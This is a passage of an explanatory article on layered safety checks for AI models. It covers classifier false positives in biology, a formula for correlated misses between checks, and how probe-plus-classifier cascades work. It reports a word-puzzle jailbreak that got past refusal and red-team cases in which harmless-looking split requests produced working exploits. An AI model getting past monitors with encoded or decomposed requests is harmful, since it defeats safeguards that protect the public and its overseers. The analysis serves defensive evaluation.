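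In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests, but that figure doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the November version keeps strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and that organizations with beneficial uses can apply for access to Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

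Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards, across all subjects, triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions at launch. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5, which is a share of individual queries and comes from a system with a narrower purpose.

### When several checks miss the same attack

A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses. If two checks miss shares $p$ and $q$ of attacks, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

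$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Two independent checks that each miss 5 percent of attacks ($p = q = 0.05$) would together miss 0.25 percent. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises this to about 0.7 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with an outside classifier's scores than two outside classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier also worked better than using either alone, although the researchers chose the weights for combining them on the same attacks they used for testing. The probe and the classifier are still not independent, because they learned from the same kind of synthetic data and another constitutional classifier supplied the probe's training labels. If the constitution leaves out a kind of harm, both may miss it.

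The classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. Anthropic allows for this by setting a low threshold for the probe. In one system, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the system refused 0.05 percent.

Reading the model's activations helps little if the model never recognizes the harm. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an encoded request may not produce the signal SALO needs. In the word-puzzle jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a detector that read only the prompt would probably have failed, as refusal did. One that kept reading during the reply might have caught the request once the model spelled it out. A separate classifier may recognize disguised requests that the model misses, though a smaller one may also miss some that the model can decode.

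Sometimes no single exchange contains enough evidence of harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes about 74 hours of attacks by Trajectory Labs, a testing company. In ten reported cases, the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed individually, without stating the overall aim to Fable. Four of these cases ended in a working exploit, each with help from a less capable model. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim.

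Adding another classifier that judges each exchange separately would do little about such cases, even if it used a different model and different training data. An independent layer would need different evidence, such as a user's activity across conversations or proof of who the user is and what work they do. Anthropic uses access controls and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. To measure how independent the layers are, developers would have to run every layer on the same attacks, including those an earlier layer would normally block or never pass on, and count how often the layers all fail on the same attack.
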